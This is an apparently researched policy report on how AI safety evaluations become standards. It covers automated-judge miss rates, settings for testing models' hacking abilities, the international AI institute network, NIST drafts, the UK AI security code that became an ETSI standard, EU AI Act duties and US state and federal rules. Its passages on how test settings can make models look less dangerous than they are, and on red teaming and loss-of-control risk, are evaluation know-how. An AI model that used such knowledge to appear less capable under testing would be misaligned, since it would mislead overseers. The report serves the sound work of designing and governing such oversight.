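| | First model | Second model |
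|---|---|---|
| Responses that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Overall agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with people more often on the second model, but it missed a larger share of that model's unacceptable responses. A developer could truthfully report 95% agreement for a judge that missed almost two-thirds of the unacceptable responses. A standard should therefore require developers to report the share a judge misses, measured separately for each language.

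### Which settings a standard should fix

The cybersecurity strand tested settings more systematically. Its organisers changed one thing at a time, starting from a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The choice of benchmark had the biggest effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference.

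Higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. The report's detailed analysis and its summary contradict each other on which model was which, a small error that would matter in a standard. The models probably responded differently because of two other settings, which restrict the words a model can choose. The organisers left these restrictions off for the sensitive model but set them for the other. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still run rather different tests. Korea varied an agent's temperature between 0 and 1 in the fraud and data-leak tasks and found no significant change in safety. A standard should require evaluators to record all the sampling settings and try a few combinations for each model, since one fixed temperature would not affect every model in the same way.

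Token limits need a similar approach. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, even though one model had reached it in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark. The limit was adequate for these two models, though it may not be for newer ones. The network's guide cites other work by UK AISI in which higher limits raised success rates on hacking tasks. A fixed limit written into a standard in 2025 could thus make later models look less dangerous than they are. It would be safer to require evaluators to raise the limit until results stop improving, and to publish the success rate at each limit.

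Other matters can be fixed in the text itself:

- **What counts as a pass.** An agent passed a criminal task by refusing it, but failed a harmless one by refusing. A single pass rate mixes the two, so France's institute recommended separate rates for each kind of task.
- **What the judge is told.** The first instructions to the automated judges listed only ways to fail, and some successful outcomes then triggered a failure. Later instructions defined both passes and failures.
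- **How repeated attempts count.** On the easier hacking benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others. The rule for combining attempts would therefore decide the result for more than half of the tasks.
- **What to translate.** The participants had to decide whether the names of tools and variables should stay in English. Inconsistent choices sometimes broke the tools.

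These exercises are less informative about how closely two laboratories' results would agree if both ran the same test. Standards committees in other fields measure this with an interlaboratory trial, in which every participant follows one written procedure and the organisers publish the spread of results. The network has members in enough countries to run such a trial.

### What the British and American institutes learned from logs

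UK AISI and the US centre published a joint paper on log analysis in 2026, and the network's *Best Practice* refers evaluators to it. The guide advises evaluators to keep separate logs for the model and for any automated judge, to label each run by purpose, and to start with small runs that expose faults using few resources. If another model searches the logs, its findings need the same human checks as an automated judge's grades.

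The hacking tests show why this is worth the effort. Both models ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. One model gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and called a nonexistent tool in a third of all its attempts. Counting only successes would have made all of these look like the same lack of skill. Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks that models repeatedly failed because of faults in the environment.

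The two institutes also share code. The US did not take part in the third exercise, but the participants ran the US centre's version of one of the hacking benchmarks with UK AISI's software. Technical staff can evidently keep using each other's tools while their governments diverge on policy.

### Who runs the tests

An international test is more credible if the participants can check it themselves. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but has no recorded role in running a model in any of the three. Canada has no such role on record either, so national income does not fully explain who ran the models. The published records do not show whether either country wanted a different role.

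The division of work probably affected quality. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part to check the Telugu and Hindi results, and Kenya could annotate the Kiswahili results but did not control the judge. In their 2026 study, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. That would make an exercise slower and more expensive, but other countries would find it harder to dismiss a standard based on it as the work of two or three rich countries.

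### Fort's three models, two years on

In 2024 Fort set out three ways for the institutes to take part in setting international standards. Fort scored each on responsiveness (how quickly standards are written and revised), legitimacy (the trust and involvement of those affected) and technical expertise.

| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
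| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All states, through SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terminology; ways for systems to work together |

The scores are Fort's judgements, not measurements. The paper presents the models as complementary. For example, like-minded states could draft a document quickly and then submit it to SC 42.

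The network is the closest thing to the first model. It includes most of the Seoul signatories, plus Kenya, though Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. The joint tests support Fort's high score for expertise, and Kenya's limited role is consistent with the low score for legitimacy. Responsiveness is more doubtful, because the network took 20 months from its founding to publish a non-binding guide that leaves agents for later, while some ISO standards have taken 18 months. But members spent much of that time on joint tests, and they finished the guide about five months after publishing their points of consensus.

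Fort also warned that this model would need political support and wider mandates, especially for UK AISI. The UK now coordinates the network, which gives it some of the leading role Fort had in mind. But common safety thresholds, Fort's main example for this group, look less likely than they did in 2024 because the US centre is now under orders to resist foreign regulation.

The second model has fared worst. China now has an association that represents it in meetings with foreign institutes, which reduces one practical obstacle, but the political obstacle has grown. The US centre's tasks include assessing Chinese models for security flaws and censorship, which makes it an awkward partner for building trust. Fort hoped that preparations for the 2025 summit in France might provide the diplomatic push, but all three published joint tests went ahead without China.

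The third model has changed least. SC 42 had 39 participating countries when Fort wrote and 45 in Roberts and Ziosi's later count, so it can now more credibly claim to speak for many states. Its ties to the institutes remain weak. To strengthen them, Fort proposed that institutes advise their national standards bodies and nominate experts for SC 42's working groups. This remains the most practical of the three proposals because it requires no new treaty or forum. SC 42's slowness matters less for terminology than for test methods.

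### Whether to include China

One argument for including China is that a cyberattack by an AI agent can cross any border, and China has developers close to the frontier. Tests that Chinese laboratories do not recognise will therefore cover only part of the danger, and developers elsewhere may resist safeguards that their Chinese competitors can skip. Fort adds that common standards could ease a dangerous race between China and the US, and notes that Chinese officials attended the first two AI safety summits and held talks with the US in Geneva. Leaving China out also has a practical drawback, since Australia annotated the network's Mandarin tests and Canada its Cantonese ones.

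The opposing case is strongest where sharing a method would also share a capability. A rival could use an evaluator's knowledge of how to bring out a model's full hacking ability, and some test results bear directly on national security. Companies might also refuse to give an institute early access if they expected its findings to reach Beijing. Fort cites concerns that the Chinese government has tried to manipulate international organisations. China may not want to join a group made up largely of American allies.

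Both sets of arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of information. In their 2024 commentary, Adan and colleagues list several kinds that carry little risk: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, evaluation software, and the definition of an AI incident. Much of this is already public. They suggest that particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical bodies could join as associates or observers, with access to some of the work. Members could then discuss definitions and public benchmarks with Chinese experts while keeping biological and cyber methods to a smaller group. The main objection is political, since the American member might leave the network if China were given any formal seat.

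China and the US do contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of the first AI safety summit in 2023 and appeared in its first full edition in January 2025. About 30 countries, including China and the US, nominated experts to its advisory panel. In 2024, when the report had an earlier title, Adan and colleagues saw it as a process the network could supply with technical expertise.

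The report is most useful for standards work before drafting begins. A committee with Chinese and American members could cite it to establish that a risk deserves a test, without relying on either government's assessment. Designing the test requires more detailed work, because a literature review does not specify prompts, token limits or scoring rules.

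## Handing a draft to a standards organisation

NIST's guidelines and the international network's guide are still only advice from the bodies that published them. To make such a text a standard, the publishing body has to take it through the consensus procedure of an organisation such as ISO or ETSI and give up control of the wording. NIST has been preparing two drafts for this since 2025. The UK has already done it with a code on AI security, which became a European Standard within 19 months of its first public draft.

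### NIST's zero drafts

NIST announced its "zero drafts" pilot in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long to write and that too few kinds of experts help write them. Larger groups usually take longer to agree, so NIST holds the broad discussion before the formal procedure begins, when people can contribute without joining a committee or learning its rules.

The agency first proposes topics and asks the public which ones matter most and how much each should cover. It looks for topics with an established body of research and adjusts their scope to avoid overlap with existing projects. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It chose two of four candidates: public documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It set aside a map of terms for the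 parts of AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. It may return to these two if it extends the pilot.

Anyone can comment by email, and organisations can host listening sessions for NIST staff. The NIST AI Consortium and a working group of federal agencies also contribute, according to NIST slides from March 2026. Written comments become part of the public record. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, praised the documentation outline for recognising that different readers need different documents. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the outline's scope. The participants are more varied than those on most standards committees, but they advise NIST, which decides what goes into the draft.

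### The first draft: documenting datasets and models

The documentation draft came out in July 2026 as NIST AI 300-1. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains a template for datasets, another for models, and advice on how to organise the work. Users can extend the templates through "profiles". The draft also covers trade-offs. For example, detailed evaluation results help a customer judge whether a model is suitable, but they may also help an attacker.

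The draft follows ISO's drafting conventions so that a committee can use the text with few changes. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In a voluntary standard, a requirement applies only to an organisation that claims to conform. NIST explains this at some length, presumably because a federal document full of "shall" could look like regulation.

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had already narrowed the subject from whole AI systems to datasets and models. The July draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes a filter that screens a chatbot's answers. Two products that use the same model with different safeguards could therefore have the same model documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz found too little literature on documenting complete systems and no principled reason to include some extra components but not others.

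The Center for Democracy & Technology replied that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, and pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. A committee can hardly agree on a practice that few organisations follow. But an AI agent consists of a model, its tools and its permissions, so a document about the model alone omits much of what a buyer needs to know.

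NIST plans to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42's members would have to accept it. The usual consensus procedure would then apply. NIST describes itself as "just one voice among many" in the later stages, and does not expect to maintain its own version.

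Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and the next step is a revised and possibly final version. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST may still use later comments in its contributions to the formal process. The TEVV draft is further behind. NIST took comments on an outline until 12 September 2025, and its project page still listed only that outline at the end of July 2026. The document will help organisations design a suitable approach to testing but will not focus on particular test methods.

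No zero draft has yet become a standard, so there is no evidence that the method saves time. If INCITS/AI proposed the documentation draft on 1 January 2027 and every vote succeeded, SC 42's default comment and voting periods alone would last until late September 2027, about 30 months after NIST announced the pilot. Any time saved would have to come from the drafting inside the committee, which has no fixed length and could be considerably shorter if it started from a nearly complete text.

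### Fast-track procedures and Publicly Available Specifications

ISO and IEC also have faster routes for texts that someone else has already written. Under the fast-track procedure, an existing standard goes straight to the enquiry vote without committee drafting. An outside organisation can also submit its own specification for approval as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). For instance, a consortium that maintains a widely used benchmark could seek ISO/IEC status for it this way.

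These procedures save much of their time by cutting stages at which experts from other countries could have changed the text. Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny increases the risk of corporate capture, and that even these procedures are slow compared with AI development. The procedures are best suited to a document that many organisations already use and few want to rewrite. They suit a new test for dangerous capabilities poorly, because experts from other countries would most want to examine its details. A zero draft avoids this problem because it arrives early enough for the committee to change it, but it must then go through a full-length procedure.

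### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

For AI agents, NIST has so far given companies more of the initiative. On 17 February 2026 its AI centre launched a programme with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work:

- helping industry develop standards for agents, and strengthening US leadership in international standards bodies;
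- supporting open-source protocols, the shared technical rules that let agents communicate with other software;
- researching agent security and identity.

NIST asked for evidence instead of including a draft standard in the launch or naming a committee to write one. In addition to the centre's request for information on agent security, the laboratory took comments until 2 April on a paper about identity and authorisation, or how other software recognises an agent and decides what it may do. The centre also planned listening sessions from April on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI.

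Leaving protocols to industry makes sense for compatibility, which companies already want. It makes less sense for security, because much of the harm from a weak protocol can fall on other people. Companies may build a protocol into so many products that a standards committee later has little choice but to accept its security weaknesses. NIST's security research will have more effect if it reaches the protocol's designers before that happens.

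### From British research to a European Standard

The clearest completed example is the British code for protecting AI systems from attacks, such as planting harmful material in training data. It comes from conventional cybersecurity rather than testing for dangerous capabilities. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the code with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The published documents mention UK AISI only as background, so this research reached a standards organisation without going through the country's AI institute.

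| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The NCSC publishes guidelines on secure AI development with its US counterpart; agencies from 18 countries sign up to them |
| 15 May 2024 | DSIT publishes a draft code with 12 principles, along with supporting research |
| 9 August 2024 | The consultation closes with 123 responses |
| 31 January 2025 | The government publishes the final Code, with 13 principles, and an implementation guide |
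| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September 2025 | ETSI starts the approval procedure for a European Standard, EN 304 223 |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the research behind the draft. A risk assessment found weaknesses at every stage of an AI system's life and collected 22 examples of attacks, only a few of which were real incidents; the rest were demonstrations. A literature review by the security company Mindgard extracted 45 different recommendations from 67 sources. In a survey of 350 businesses that used or were considering AI, 47% had no security practices specific to it and another 13% were unsure. These studies showed there was a problem and gathered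 expert advice on it but, as the government describes them, did not measure whether following the advice reduces successful attacks.

Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Only 45% thought the text had enough detail, while 32% thought it did not and the rest were unsure. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) calls the 45% "a majority", although it is less than half. DSIT kept the provisions general and commissioned the implementation guide to supply more detail.

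techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations and not prescriptive requirements. It also noted that voluntary codes can turn into law. The UK had already gone from a 2018 code for internet-connected consumer devices to mandatory requirements. Other respondents wanted the AI security requirements to become mandatory immediately.

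DSIT chose ETSI because companies have a large role there, its standards are free to read, and its procedure is usually fast. ETSI finished the technical specification eleven weeks after the government published the Code. National standards organisations then voted to approve the European Standard, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports.

### What the text gained and lost

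Most substantive changes came between the British draft and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The European Standard repeats the Code's provisions almost word for word, so one column covers both. "Operators" are organisations that put an AI system to use.

| Subject | Draft of May 2024 | Final Code and EN 304 223 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring a system | No provision | Developers and operators shall securely delete the relevant data and settings | Added |
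| Checking for tampering | Developers should record cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints for files | Developers shall release hashes for the model components they share | Strengthened |
| Logs | Operators should log all inputs and outputs | Operators shall log system and user actions | Stronger duty, vaguer scope |
| Staff training material | Organisations shall review it at least every six months | Organisations shall review it regularly | Softened |
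| Recovery from an attack | Operators shall be able to restore a safe version | Operators should be able to do so | Softened |
| Safeguards on outputs | Developers and operators shall provide effective safeguards outside the AI model | They should make human oversight possible | Softened |
| New functions in a model | Developers shall tell users and let them opt out | Operators shall tell users before updating a model | Opt-out lost |
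| Red teaming | Evaluations should include it or other adversarial testing | No provision | Lost |

Red teaming means attacking a system as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses. The government removed it from the draft after some respondents called the testing provisions too prescriptive, and noted that no international framework for red teaming had been agreed. The final text recommends independent security testers with relevant skills but does not specify what they should do. The government therefore dropped the provision closest to current research partly because nobody had yet standardised it. SC 42 has since taken up the subject, and by March 2026 its series on testing AI included two parts on red teaming.

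Some responsibility for testing also moved from developers to operators. The draft required developers to check that their models performed as intended. The final text requires operators, with developers' support, to test a system before deploying it. Developers must still put their releases through a security assessment. Testing by operators suits a bank that knows how it will use a chatbot, but it is less suitable for finding a flaw deep inside a model, because an operator may have neither the access nor the skill to find it.

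ETSI made fewer changes. Its April 2025 specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including Google's security framework and an OpenAI policy on preparing for severe risks. The December 2025 standard, which has the same title, lists all of these as background reading. This change formally loosened the text but improved it, because conformity to a European Standard should not depend on a policy that a company can rewrite.

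The European Standard also explains how its categories correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. For example, a developer can be a "provider" under the Act. The standard refers readers to ETSI specification TS 104 216 for ways to check whether a system conforms. The British Code was meant to supplement a UK code for software suppliers, but the European Standard drops that connection.

Some of the Code's wording survived by accident. The European Standard still justifies its "end-users" category by the expectations that "the voluntary Code" sets for other groups. It also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably should say "indirectly affected". These passages remained after months of review, so the reviewers probably did not rework the text very closely.

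ETSI could move quickly because the British consultation had already settled most of the content. But of the organisations that gave their location in that consultation, 54% were in the UK and only 7% elsewhere in Europe, and standards bodies across Europe then had to adopt the result. Those bodies had a vote, and the provisions are mostly uncontroversial, so the imbalance may not have changed the standard much. It would matter more for a standard on bias or acceptable risk, where countries disagree.

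National adoption began almost at once. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry lists no related EU directive or regulation, so approval as a European Standard did not by itself make the text a harmonised standard. The British government had promised to update its Code to match ETSI's version, but its page for the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), lists no update since January 2025.

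### Fairness in language models as a harder case

The ETSI standard mostly applies familiar security practices to AI. Roberts and Ziosi studied a less settled subject, fairness in large language models, to see how standards organisations cope when experts disagree about both the technology and the goal. Their 50 interviews included users of standards and people in competing bodies such as industry consortia, because those who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. Such interviews show what insiders see as problems but not how common each problem is. Roberts and Ziosi also do not present fairness as representative of all AI standards.

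Older research on bias mostly concerned systems that sort people into groups, such as software that selects job applicants. An evaluator can count how many men and women the software selects. A language model produces text for many purposes, so evaluators often have no single outcome to count. A company that builds on the model may also know little about its training. Methods designed for the older systems may therefore not apply.

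Countries also define discrimination differently. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group may face discrimination if its selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. If an employer selects half of the male applicants, it should select at least 40% of the women. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. An ISO/IEC report on bias largely avoids the issue by treating bias as a special kind of inaccuracy. Committees can agree on that definition more easily, but it does not settle what a fair outcome would be.

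The interviewees described civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries as underrepresented. ISO's shortest standard timetable at the time of the study was 18 months, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs longer than that to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that representatives funded by large technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. But some interviewees said that efforts to bring in more people had slowed the work, because new arrivals reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

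Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and participants from poorer countries, better training, and formal credit for academic contributions. They also want standards organisations to make more use of NIST's zero drafts. Some civil society participants sceptical of such schemes told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation gives meaningful influence. NIST's plan partly supports this criticism, since people who comment on a zero draft have no vote when SC 42 later changes it.

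### A division of labour

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards organisations should focus on "trailing-edge" questions, where practice is fairly settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster bodies such as AI institutes and industry consortia. ISO might publish a standard on how a company should organise its evaluations, assign responsibility and keep records, while an institute would maintain the detailed test methods and update them as models changed. Roberts and Ziosi considered relying on faster ISO procedures instead, but concluded these would weaken consensus and still be slower than institutes and consortia.

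The recent drafts follow much of this pattern. EN 304 223 requires security testing but does not prescribe a method, the TEVV draft will not focus on particular methods, and the documentation draft does not cover whole systems because practice is immature. The connection to the institutes is still the weak point. Even the zero drafts come from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not its AI centre.

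It can be hard for a committee to decide when a question is settled. If it waits for complete agreement, companies may already have built their own practices into products. If it acts too early, it may standardise a method that researchers are about to abandon. Informed people can also disagree about how mature a field is, as the dispute over system documentation shows. In such cases, a committee could publish a Technical Specification first and decide later whether the text should become a full standard.

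### Who decides the details

The best objection to this division of labour is that it may lack legitimacy. Under Roberts and Ziosi's proposal, an institute or consortium would often choose the tasks and the pass mark, which matter most because they determine how demanding a test is. An institute answers to one government and a consortium to its members, so other countries and the public would have little say in those choices.

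The objection is strongest for pass marks and weakest for technical settings. Specialists can best decide how to keep records of a test or how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. But how much risk the public should accept is a political question. Standards committees are also poorly placed to answer it, because participation is uneven and members tend to treat disagreements as technical. A legislature or an accountable regulator should set the acceptable level of risk, and an institute can then work out how to measure whether a model exceeds it.

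Splitting the work between several bodies also makes forum shopping easier, meaning that a company or government can choose the organisation most likely to produce the result it wants. Interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents, and some leading AI developers are largely absent from formal committees and take part in faster bodies instead. Governments choose their forums too. The UK had respectable reasons for going to ETSI, but a government with a weaker text could give the same reasons.

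Roberts and Ziosi expect closer partnerships to reduce forum shopping by giving each body a clear role. That will work only if the general standard restricts which test methods count. If it requires only an "appropriate" benchmark, a developer can pick the easiest one. A standards organisation could accept only methods that meet published conditions, such as independence from the developer being tested, open comment on the draft and a public answer to the main objections. The institute could still update its method quickly, and committee members would have to agree only on the conditions.

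## How a technical document gains legal or commercial force

A voluntary technical document becomes binding only when a government, a court or a customer attaches consequences to following or ignoring it. The approval of ETSI's AI security standard, for example, gave companies that follow it no legal advantage. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Some American states require developers to explain how they use standards, and federal agencies can write standards into contracts. Since June 2026, the US government has also held back particular models using criteria it has not published.

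### From request to presumption in the EU

The AI Act places many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify an accuracy figure or a test method.

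Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe how such duties become concrete. Lawmakers set general obligations, standards and Commission acts work out what these mean for particular technologies, and engineers turn the result into software requirements and tests. A harmonised standard takes five steps to reach the middle of that chain:

1. The Commission requests standards on named subjects. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
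2. Experts write the drafts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. They take over ISO/IEC texts where these fit. ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit well enough, because it is built around an organisation's own objectives and the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore began a separate standard on quality management.
3. National bodies comment and vote.
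4. The Commission, with help from outside consultants, checks the text against its request and the Act.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A standard on logging therefore doesn't help a provider accused of using poor training data. Providers may ignore the standard and meet the law in another way, but they must then prove compliance without the presumption.

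A company that sells software for identifying people by their faces can assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it generally needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Applying the standards can therefore save the company months of work and a substantial fee, which gives them commercial force even though they are voluntary.

### Late standards and new dates

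JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October CEN and CENELEC agreed to let it publish urgent standards straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. This saved months but removed one of the last chances to object.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives two reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment bodies, so finishing the standards on time would not have been enough to avoid the delay.

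| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for the purposes in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties only after confirming that standards and other aids were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states instead chose a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Fixed dates make planning easier and remove an incentive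 for companies to drag out the drafting, but the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that does not meet the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard is about to appear in the Official Journal. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good. An accountable public body would then control the drafting, but the Commission would lose much of the unpaid expert labour in JTC 21 and be more exposed to blame for a bad technical choice.

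Postponement can also exempt more systems, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while an identical one launched a month later would have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

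Under the amendment's recitals, the Commission should also ask the standards organisations, "without undue delay", for further standards covering companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and an older product law. Until machinery has its own AI standards, following the AI Act's harmonised standards will also create a presumption of conformity with the machinery regulation, so a standard written for one law can gain legal force under another.

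### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's programme concerns high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025, and no harmonised standard covers those duties. Until one does, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission an adequate alternative means of compliance.

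The AI Office organised the drafting of the code, which began at the end of September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text in working groups. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts, and model providers also had separate workshops. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after drafting began. JTC 21 works far more slowly, mainly because national bodies vote on its standards, whereas the chairs decided the wording of the code. The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate.

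OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A signatory commits itself to a sequence of work:

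- Write a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and what the company will do at each.
- Examine at least four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.
- Run state-of-the-art evaluations, with enough effort to bring out the model's full ability, and normally involve independent outside evaluators.
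- Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold back or restrict the model if it is not.
- Give the AI Office a report on the model, and report serious incidents within between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

Under the code, the signatory decides where the unacceptable level begins but has to justify the choice to the AI Office. The code also doesn't specify the exact tests, so the institutes' documents could become legally relevant. If the AI Office came to treat the international network's *Best Practice* or NIST's AI 800-2 as evidence of the state of the art, a developer that ignored them would have to explain why.

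The code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying duties. The AI Office helped to produce the code, judges whether companies meet it and investigates those that do not. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues call the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no legal independence from the Commission.

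### State laws and government contracts

American states have asked developers to publish their own safety rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not list approved documents, so a developer may choose which to cite and how closely to follow them.

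A company's duty to follow its own framework matters more. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company writes in its framework that it will evaluate its models according to AI 800-2, it turns NIST's advice into a commitment that the state can enforce. Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise little.

Since amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act has closely followed California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with such laws and says that none of them guarantees an adequate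 framework.

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. A company that discovers its own violation through testing or internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. The statute refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST could change what the defence requires by revising a voluntary document, and a president could do the same by ordering a revision.

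Purchasing may be the quickest way for the US centre's own work to gain legal or commercial force. The centre has an agreement on evaluating AI for federal purchases with the General Services Administration, which buys software and services for much of the federal government. An agency can ask a supplier for test results in a particular form without a new statute. If a large customer asks for an AI 800-2 report, the supplier will probably produce one for its other customers too.

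One precedent is NIST's SP 800-171, a cybersecurity guideline on protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. The Department of Defense put it into a standard contract clause and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. Thousands of companies then had to follow a document that NIST had no power to impose. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud case. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle such allegations. But many suppliers were slow to comply while the government took their word for it, and the department later added outside assessments. A clause that cites an AI testing guideline would need similar checks.

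### How testing became a condition of release

Federal policy on frontier models changed within a few weeks in 2026, without any new law. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House drafted an order on testing such models but cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the president's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called to object. Twelve days later, the president signed a version that cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

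The White House order of 2 June instructs security agencies and the Treasury to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The agencies consult NIST, among other bodies. Lawfare observed that the order placed model review with the security establishment, although the civilian standards office had run the government's frontier evaluations until then.

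The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that helped novices with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

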